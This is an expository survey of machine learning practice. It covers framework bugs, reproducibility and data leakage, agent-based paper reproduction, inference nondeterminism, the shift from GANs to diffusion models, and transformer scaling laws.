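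The two designs have since converged. TensorFlow made immediate execution its default in 2019, and PyTorch added an optional compiler in 2023. Dean says the importance of such open-source tools "cannot be overstated", because they let researchers try ideas quickly and build on each other's work. But he doesn't measure the effect in his essay, and his employer made TensorFlow. Raff's results provide weak independent support. He succeeded more often than expected in reproducing papers that needed a graphics chip, and suspected that PyTorch and TensorFlow were the reason, but he could not reproduce any that needed a cluster of computers.

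### Bugs that do not stop training

A bug in an ordinary program often makes it crash or give an obviously wrong answer, but a training program with a bug may run to the end and produce a model that works, only worse than it should. Gradient descent partly compensates for the bug by adjusting the model's parameters. Since nobody knows beforehand how low the loss should go, a poor result could as easily come from a bad learning rate, too little data or a weak idea as from a bug.

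*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported in the published code of 1,149 machine learning papers. It sorted them into immediate crashes, late crashes, silently wrong setups and silently wrong numbers. Silently wrong setups were the largest group at every conference examined, at 52–59% of reports. The sample includes only papers with at least one reported problem, so it can't show how common faults are overall. It probably understates the share of silent faults, because users can report only what they notice.

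A volunteer group called Tensorfork ran into such a fault around 2020. *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, an essay by one of its members, describes how the group tried to train BigGAN, an image generator DeepMind had introduced in 2018, using a public reimplementation called compare_gan. Training ran and the images improved, but they never became as good as DeepMind's.

The fault was in the starting value of γ, the learned scale in batch normalisation. It was effectively 1 in DeepMind's version and 0 in compare_gan, so compare_gan's layer at first multiplied its signal by zero and passed on only the constant β. Training could move γ away from zero, and the network slowly recovered part of what it had lost. Some engineers start γ at zero on purpose in the last normalisation layer of a residual block, so that the block begins by passing on its input unchanged.

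The error affected only models trained from scratch, so the code looked sound when the group loaded DeepMind's trained parameters into compare_gan. The loaded values of γ replaced the faulty starting ones, and the program produced good pictures. Shawn Presser, a member of the group, eventually found the wrong value by comparing the program's computational graph with DeepMind's, one operation at a time, but the group had already disbanded.

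The essay is a participant's recollection, and it reports no second training run with the fault corrected, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall came from γ. Some of the group's runs had also stopped long before training was complete. Presser found the fault by comparing the program with a second one that should have been identical, which he could do without knowing what a good loss would be. Shared code makes such comparisons possible, though it also gives everyone who uses it the same bugs.

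### Technical debt in finished systems

Companies that put models into products found further problems in the software around them. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described these in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is a programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts create later. The paper argues that machine learning systems have all the usual kinds of debt and several more, which are hard to detect because they arise from how parts of the system interact rather than from any one piece of code.

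Their central example is entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If an engineer alters or removes one of a model's 20 inputs, training will change the weight the model gives to the other 19. Improving one part of a system can therefore make the whole worse. Some models also influence their own future training data, as when a system learns from clicks on the items it displayed. Other software may come to rely on a model's output without the model's developers knowing, so that a harmless-looking update breaks something elsewhere.

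Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might consist of at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. Their paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. It does explain why better frameworks improved training sooner than they improved reliability in use. A framework can supply a correct gradient, but it has no way of knowing that another team has changed the units of an input. (The very large training runs of later years needed yet another kind of software, to recover when one of thousands of chips fails.)

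### Did results become repeatable?

If shared tools made research more reliable, it should also have become easier for other people to repeat. Researchers test whether a result can be repeated by either rerunning the original code or writing new code from the paper's description. Writing new code is harder, but it can reveal that the result depends on a bug or on a detail the paper leaves out.

Raff took the second approach with 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He never looked at the authors' code, and generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 of them (63.5%). Papers that were easy to read and stated their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproduced, but he found no detectable relation between success and the year of publication or whether the authors had released their code. Raff also sent authors questions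 about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not.

Authors' replies may have supplied missing details, but those with sound results may also have been more willing to reply. One person chose and tried to reproduce all the papers, many of them on well-known methods. The flat trend shows that descriptions in papers had not clearly improved, but it is weak evidence about whether released code had become easier to run.

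In 2019 the NeurIPS conference, formerly NIPS, tried to make its research easier to reproduce. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures: a policy that encouraged authors to release code, a checklist that they had to fill in, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. The checklist also exposed gaps in practice. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply to their work. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the research itself.

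*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate, that 28% of AI papers were reproducible in 2014 and 64% in 2024. It counted papers that shared code and data, then applied success rates from an earlier study, without rerunning the experiments. The earlier study had reproduced six of seven papers with both code and open data (86%) and five of 15 with open data alone (33%). The evidence for increased sharing is solid, but the reproducibility estimate is based on so few tests that one more failure among the seven would have lowered the 86% rate to 71%.

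Closer checks of recent papers suggest that released code is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. The system could retrieve code for 87 of them, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. The most common faults were omitted code and mismatches between the paper and the program. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies the system reported and judged only 1.7% of those reports incorrect.

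### Data leakage

A result can also be repeatable and still wrong. One cause is data leakage, which occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, making its test score too high. The simplest case is testing a model on the examples it learned from. A less obvious case is a study that claims its model works on new patients but includes pictures of the same patient in both the training and the test data.

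*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, a running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The totals include only papers in which somebody looked for errors and found them, so they are a lower bound and don't measure how common leakage is.

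Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which passed information between them. Another used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They could not have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Better frameworks don't prevent such errors, because the code runs exactly as written, and easy-to-use software may even have spread the problem to fields with less experience of it.

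### AI agents that reproduce papers

Reproduction takes so much skilled labour that few people attempt it, but AI agents could change that. CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to install the software, run the experiments and answer questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the hardest version. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

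Better models were only part of the reason. Nadgir and colleagues had also corrected the test after finding errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers an agent could read from existing files. The software through which a model runs commands also made a large difference. On the same corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the software that came with CORE-Bench and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex. In a small randomised trial in which people reproduced 20 papers, help from an agent cut the time by more than half.

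But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, withholds the authors' code and asks agents to rebuild 20 papers from scratch. The best agent in the original tests earned 21% of the available marks. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used whatever the authors of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers had actually released. They chose one central result from each paper in advance and tested four agents, with these best scores:

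| What the authors released | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained parameters | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so stronger agents may do considerably better. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their allowed computing time, so time was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to reimplement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which leaves silent bugs in place. In another 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the permitted range. Without a human reproduction for comparison, nobody can say whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible.

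Large audits by agents have the same difficulty. SAI Labs used agents to check all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another leading conference, and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that 105 reproductions ran to completion and that common obstacles were missing files, broken software dependencies and public models that were no longer available. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a volunteer project covering 2,226 papers from the same conference. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. If an agent fails to reproduce a paper, that is a reason to examine the paper more closely, but it does not yet prove the paper wrong.

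### Different answers from the same model

Even a model with fixed parameters can give different answers to the same question. Chat systems usually choose words partly at random, but answers can still vary when the operator turns off this randomness so that the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

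Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. This is also why the TensorFlow users in the "alchemy" talk got different solutions from the same numbers.

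The rounding in a language model's answer depends on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users together, and the usual routines for running the model split up their sums differently depending on the size of the group. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. Many engineers blamed the varying answers on chips that finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. He found that the usual routines mostly avoid this problem and give the same result whenever they process the same group of requests.

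Horace He's team asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team used routines that split the sums in the same way however many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same. These routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Operators can thus have repeatable output if they accept the slower speed, though a repeatable answer may still be wrong. These small numerical differences cause more serious trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the text and another learns from it.

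### The hardware lottery

Tools may also influence which ideas succeed. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Existing tools make some operations fast and easy, so researchers try ideas that use those operations. An idea that needs other operations runs slowly, gives disappointing results and attracts little further work.

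Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that succeeded only after suitable hardware arrived. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the many parallel multiplications they require, which graphics chips later made practical. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, may be in a similar position today, because current chips and frameworks handle some of their operations badly.

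One objection is that ideas also shape hardware. Dean recounts that researchers had made neural networks run up to 72.6 times faster on graphics chips by 2008, well before anyone sold chips designed for deep learning. The successes that followed led Google to build its own chip, the TPU, around the operations neural networks use most. On this account, a promising idea can run on hardware made for other purposes until its results justify better hardware. A method that is easy to run in parallel on cheap chips also has a real advantage, not just luck.

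Hooker answers that the borrowing has become harder. A new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes years to develop, and as manufacturers specialise in today's networks, researchers with a very different idea have less general-purpose hardware to run it on. The objection is strongest for ideas close enough to existing ones to give good early results on the same machines. It is hard to test whether any better idea has failed for lack of suitable tools, because the evidence would have to come from experiments that were too slow or expensive to run.

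## Image generators: from adversarial networks to diffusion models

An image generator produces new pictures that resemble the ones it learned from. In the late 2010s the leading method was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021) reports over 10,000 citations of the first GAN paper in 2020 alone. By 2022 most of the best-known new generators used other methods, chiefly diffusion, which is far easier to train. Researchers still disagree about whether GANs failed or merely went out of fashion.

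### Training two networks against each other

A classifier's training pictures come with right answers. A generator starts from random numbers, and no particular picture is the right answer to them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this problem by training a second network to supply the loss. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Both train on one formula:

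min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real picture and E means the average. Training moves the discriminator's parameters to raise this value, which pushes D towards 1 for real pictures and towards 0 for generated ones. It moves the generator's parameters to lower the value, which requires pictures that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police.

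*Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) proved that the method works under ideal conditions. If training could adjust the generator's probabilities directly, and the discriminator were always the best possible one, the generated pictures would end up with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator would give every picture a ½ probability of being real. But real training adjusts the parameters of a network, so the proof does not apply. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledged that there was no theoretical argument either that GANs should converge or that they shouldn't.

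Training can stall at the start, when the discriminator easily spots the generator's poor pictures. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated picture a probability D of 0.001 of being real, and let a be the raw score it converts into that probability. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, or −0.001, so the generator gets almost no gradient when it most needs to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead. The slope of log D is 1 − D, or 0.999, which is about a thousand times larger. This "non-saturating" loss became standard.

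The networks can also circle around a solution without reaching it. The tutorial demonstrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make xy large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step at the same time, with learning rate η, then

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, with η = 0.5, the first four steps are:

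| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.4375 | 1.5 | 1.56 |

Squaring and adding the two equations shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin still grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If the players take turns, as they do in GAN training, the path in this game keeps circling without spiraling outward. In ordinary training, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss, but here each player's improvement can undo the other's.

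The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same picture. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as many views of the same dog, is common. The tutorial suggests that the order of the two optimisations may be the cause. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by always producing the picture that the discriminator rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that picture, and the generator moves on to another.

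*On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) described the prevailing view that GAN training goes wrong because the real and generated pictures hardly overlap, and proposed instead that training settles into bad local equilibria. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) still called it a mystery how mode collapse occurs in practice.

### Attempted repairs

DCGAN, from 2015, was a set of design rules for the two networks. It used batch normalisation and convolutional layers throughout, including layers that change the size of the picture. Most later GANs adopted batch normalisation, but with small mini-batches it could give all the pictures in a batch a similar colour. The tutorial shows one batch in which every picture has an orange tint and another in which every picture is green. For one remedy for mode collapse, the tutorial strongly recommends copying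 the published code, because small changes to the method made the results much worse.

The Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, replaced the original GAN loss with one based on the Wasserstein distance. With a perfect discriminator, the original loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. Suppose all the real data sit at 0 on a line and all the generated data at d. This divergence is log 2 for every d other than 0, so it doesn't show whether the generated data are getting closer to the real data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is the absolute value of d, which shrinks as the generator improves.

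To estimate this distance, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and is trained to maximise E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]. This works only if the score changes gradually from one picture to a similar one. The first version enforced this by keeping every parameter within a small range. A second version added a gradient penalty, λ(‖∇D‖ − 1)², which pushes the slope of the score towards 1. Spectral normalisation, from 2018, limits the slope by dividing each layer's parameters by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

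Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested whether the new losses were better. They gave seven kinds of GAN broadly the same network design, tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each on each of four datasets, and retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds. Reproducing the work would take nearly seven years on one graphics chip.

They scored the pictures by Fréchet inception distance, or FID, now the usual measure. It passes real and generated pictures through a trained classifier, records the output of one layer, and compares the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the two sets:

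FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and missing variety makes it worse. But FID can't detect copying, so a program that simply returned its training pictures would score extremely well.

Lucic and colleagues found that most of the methods reached similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. These are the mean scores and standard deviations for three of the seven:

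| | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

The results on faces differed more than "similar" suggests, since the gradient penalty nearly halved the original method's score. On handwritten digits, though, the same method did three times worse. A researcher could have made any of the three methods look best, or close to it, by choosing the dataset.

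The study also found that a worse method with a larger tuning budget could beat a better one with a smaller budget. Many papers reported only their best score, so a claimed improvement might have come from more tuning or a lucky random seed. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) found that the best results from text-generating GANs usually came from a lucky seed. The language-modelling papers that Melis and colleagues re-examined had the same problem. However, Lucic and colleagues used one fairly small network design and warned that larger networks might reveal larger differences between methods.

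### BigGAN and its collapses

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) instead scaled up an existing design with spectral normalisation to create BigGAN. Raising the mini-batch from 256 images to 2,048 cut its FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 12.39, and wider networks and other changes brought it to about 8.5.

Larger scale improved the pictures but made training less stable. With all the changes in place, runs with eight different seeds collapsed after about 165,000 steps, give or take 13,000. Brock and colleagues saved checkpoints and used the ones from just before the collapse. This was workable because the collapse came at a fairly consistent time, but every run still needed someone to intervene.

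A gradient penalty on the discriminator could prevent the collapse, but at the recommended strength it reduced the Inception Score, another quality measure, by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse reduced the score by 20%.

One test suggested that this happened because the discriminator had memorised the training set. It correctly judged more than 98% of its training pictures but only 50–55% of held-out ones, about as good as guessing.

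### Diffusion: learning to remove noise

Diffusion models need no discriminator. The idea dates from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality pictures from it. To make a training example, their program takes a picture x₀, picks a random step number t from 1 to 1,000, and mixes in bell-curve noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

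The number ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule, from nearly 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss is the average squared error:

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

If a pixel has value 0.5 at a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, and the noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.116. If the network predicts noise of 0.8, the squared error is 0.04.

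Predicting the noise is an ordinary regression problem, like predicting a house's price from its size. The program generated the noise, so the correct answer for each training example is known and doesn't change as the network learns. In a GAN, each network's task changes whenever the other one improves. Because diffusion training has a fixed task, a falling loss means better predictions, and nothing in the setup makes training go in circles as it does in the xy game.

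To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, from t = 1,000 down to 1:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z.

Here β_t is the share of noise for step t, and it rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The program removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t.

Removing all the noise at once would work badly. In the example above, a prediction of 0.8 would give an original pixel of about 0.85 instead of 0.5. A very noisy picture could also have come from many different originals, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of them, which looks blurred. When the noise is removed in small steps, the broad layout of the picture appears first and the details last. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026)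 gives a related reason why diffusion produces better pictures than variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator. The target of each small step is a single bell curve, which is easy for a network to predict.

On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of a leading GAN. Even with a fixed target, two of the six combinations of target and loss that they tried were unstable and gave poor pictures. Predicting the noise with the loss derived from theory was stable but gave a much worse FID of 13.51. Most of the improvement came from the simplified loss above, which leaves out the theoretical weights on the different steps.

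### Overtaking GANs on ImageNet

Diffusion models had more difficulty with ImageNet, where GANs were ahead. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected two reasons: researchers had spent years refining GAN network designs, and GANs could trade variety for better individual pictures. BigGAN did this by drawing its random inputs only from near the centre of a bell curve.

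Dhariwal and Nichol improved the diffusion network by testing changes one at a time, then introduced "classifier guidance". They trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and used its gradient at each denoising step to nudge the picture towards the intended category. A stronger nudge makes the same exchange, giving more convincing pictures with less variety.

Even with guidance, diffusion required a lot of computation. Training the best models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics chip, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on a newer chip. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reduced the computation by running diffusion on compressed pictures. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it. One version shrank each side by a factor of four, leaving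 a sixteenth as many positions to process. The diffusion model then generated a compressed picture, which the autoencoder restored to full size.

These are the published results for ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real pictures the generator covers, so higher is better.

| Model | FID | Recall | Steps per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, a later BigGAN | 6.95 | 0.28 | 1 |
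| Diffusion | 10.94 | 0.63 | 250 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 4.59 | 0.52 | 250 |
| Latent diffusion | 10.56 | 0.62 | 250 |
| Latent diffusion with guidance | 3.60 | 0.48 | 250 |

Without guidance, both diffusion models produced far more varied images than BigGAN-deep but had worse FIDs. Their stable training objective was therefore not enough to beat BigGAN-deep on FID, the field's main measure. They also needed guidance, which acts only when the finished model generates a picture.

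Latent diffusion also reduced the computation needed for text-to-image generation. Rombach and colleagues trained a 1.45-billion-parameter model on 400 million captioned pictures, and its FID of 12.63 nearly matched the 12.24 of GLIDE, a diffusion model with 6 billion parameters. They published their code and trained models, so others could build new diffusion models on the same autoencoder without retraining it. *Generative Models* (2026) still describes latent diffusion as the way to keep the computation for high-resolution generation manageable. The noise-prediction loss has also spread beyond pictures. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026), a paper on simulating physical systems, calls it widely used.

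### Why diffusion replaced GANs

The usual explanation for why diffusion models replaced GANs is that their training is stable. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen hyperparameters, which makes them hard to scale and to apply to new kinds of data. Rombach and colleagues said much the same.

Gwern Branwen, a member of Tensorfork, disagrees in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. Branwen's main evidence comes from the BigGAN paper. Brock and colleagues also trained their model on 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M dataset, more than 200 times as many as in the usual ImageNet training set. These runs remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps, without the heavy constraints that stability required on ImageNet. Branwen argues that if GANs were inherently unstable, a larger model and far more varied data should have made training less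 stable.

This is good evidence that BigGAN's collapses were partly due to too little data, and it fits the finding that the discriminator had memorised ImageNet. But in a run of the same length, the discriminator sees each JFT picture less than a two-hundredth as often as it would see an ImageNet picture, so the larger dataset may only have postponed the collapse. In practice, a long enough delay would be sufficient. Brock and colleagues concluded only that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the problem. Although training was stable, the model hadn't learned the data well. Its best FID on JFT was about 13, whereas real pictures scored 1.94.

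Tensorfork's experience supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The group trained BigGAN on about 110 million pictures from several collections, and the expected instability never appeared, but the bug in the group's code and the early end of its runs limit what this can show. Branwen also asked researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none, though few people had attempted such runs and failures often go unpublished. More tellingly, Brock told Branwen that BigGAN had no real successor because Brock's interests had changed, not because of any trouble with the method.

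In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (NeurIPS 2024), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues tested whether GANs could work without their many tricks. Aaron Gokaslan had earlier given Tensorfork one of its picture collections, so the two efforts are not entirely independent. Their model, R3GAN, uses a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated picture against a real one instead of judging it alone. This keeps the generator from succeeding easily by pushing all its pictures just past a single boundary between real and fake. R3GAN also penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's score, both on real pictures (a penalty called R1) and on generated ones (R2).

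They tested the loss on a set of composite digit pictures with exactly 1,000 kinds of image, using one small network throughout:

| Loss | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|
| Relativistic loss, both penalties | 1,000 |
| Original GAN loss, both penalties | 693 |
| Relativistic loss, R1 only | Training failed |
| Original GAN loss, R1 only | Training failed |

In this test, the two penalties together kept training stable, and the relativistic loss restored the missing variety. Huang and colleagues also proved that training with their loss converges if it starts close enough to the solution. The proof can't fully explain the stability, because it also covers the combination of the relativistic loss with R1 alone, which failed.

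They then removed the special features and tricks from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN for pictures of faces, which raised its FID after a short training run from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered this only to 11.65, but it made training stable enough for them to replace the old network with a modern residual design, which brought the FID down to 7.05. They also left out batch normalisation, one of DCGAN's original rules, because they found that it often cripples GAN training.

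After full training, R3GAN scored 2.09 on ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels. A strong diffusion model with nearly three times as many parameters scored 2.23 and needed 79 steps per image instead of one. R3GAN's recall was slightly lower, at 0.59 against about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation, so their results do not show that GANs would have matched diffusion models on those tasks.

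R3GAN shows that GANs were not inevitably unstable. The relativistic loss and both penalties had existed since 2018, two years before Ho and colleagues' paper, but nobody had combined them with a modern network in this way. R3GAN's results also qualify Lucic and colleagues' conclusion, because the choice of loss determined whether training worked at all on the digit test.

The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Because diffusion has a fixed objective, researchers could change the network, add guidance or compress the pictures without rebalancing two networks. This didn't make diffusion better straight away, but it meant that improvements came quickly and that the people who might have fixed GANs had less reason to try. None of the evidence on either side comes from a direct test, which would train both kinds of model on the same large text-to-image dataset with the same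 amount of computing and tuning.

### Adversarial losses within diffusion systems

Adversarial training remained in use. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder of latent diffusion with a discriminator that judges small patches of the reconstructed picture, because a loss based only on pixel differences would have made the results blurry. Their system uses an adversarial loss for reconstruction, where the original picture is available as a guide, and diffusion for the harder task of generating a new picture.

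GANs can also reduce the number of denoising steps. With only a few steps, each one must remove a lot of noise, and the possible results no longer form a single bell curve. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) therefore used a GAN for each large step. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, this hybrid had an FID of 3.75 with four steps, against 3.21 for Ho and colleagues' model with 1,000. Huang and colleagues also list later methods that generate 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures in one or two steps with FIDs of 2.62 and 2.77, so GANs have lost much of their speed advantage.

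## Pre-training language models: from nursed runs to managed ones

Like a diffusion model, a language model trains towards a fixed target. In pre-training, the long first stage that gives the model most of its knowledge, it learns to predict each token of ordinary text from the ones before it. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody needs to label it. Despite this fixed target, the largest runs of 2021 needed engineers on call for weeks to keep them going. By 2026, software did much of that work, although the runs still went wrong.

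The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p is 0.25, the loss for that token is about 1.39, and if p is 0.9, it is about 0.11. A model that gave equal probability to each of 250,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 12.4.

### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. An LSTM can't start on the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, which wastes much of a graphics chip's capacity for parallel work. Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed this restriction with the transformer, which they introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

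A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token. In each layer, it multiplies each list by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i and an earlier token j, it then calculates a score

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing by the total. The output for token i is the average of the values under these weights. With two scores of 2 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. This operation is called attention. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately.

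During training, a transformer layer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, because the whole passage is available from the start and no token's result depends on another's result from the same layer. The calculation for each token gives zero weight to the tokens after it. One pass over 8,192 tokens therefore yields about 8,192 predictions to learn from, mostly through large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. A finished model still has to write one token at a time. This speedup in training is in addition to the transformer's saving in computation over the LSTM.

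### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss depends on scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). With plenty of text and training time, a model with N parameters has a loss close to

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss follows similar power laws in the amount of text and the amount of computation. On a graph with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, so researchers can fit it to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one.

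A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggested using ten times as much computation for a model about 5.5 times larger, with only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and disagreed. One of their methods fitted the formula

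L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss due to limited size and limited text. The formula gives these values for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and for Chinchilla, which the team trained to test its conclusion:

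| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The two models used about the same computation, but Gopher was short of text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, as the formula predicted.

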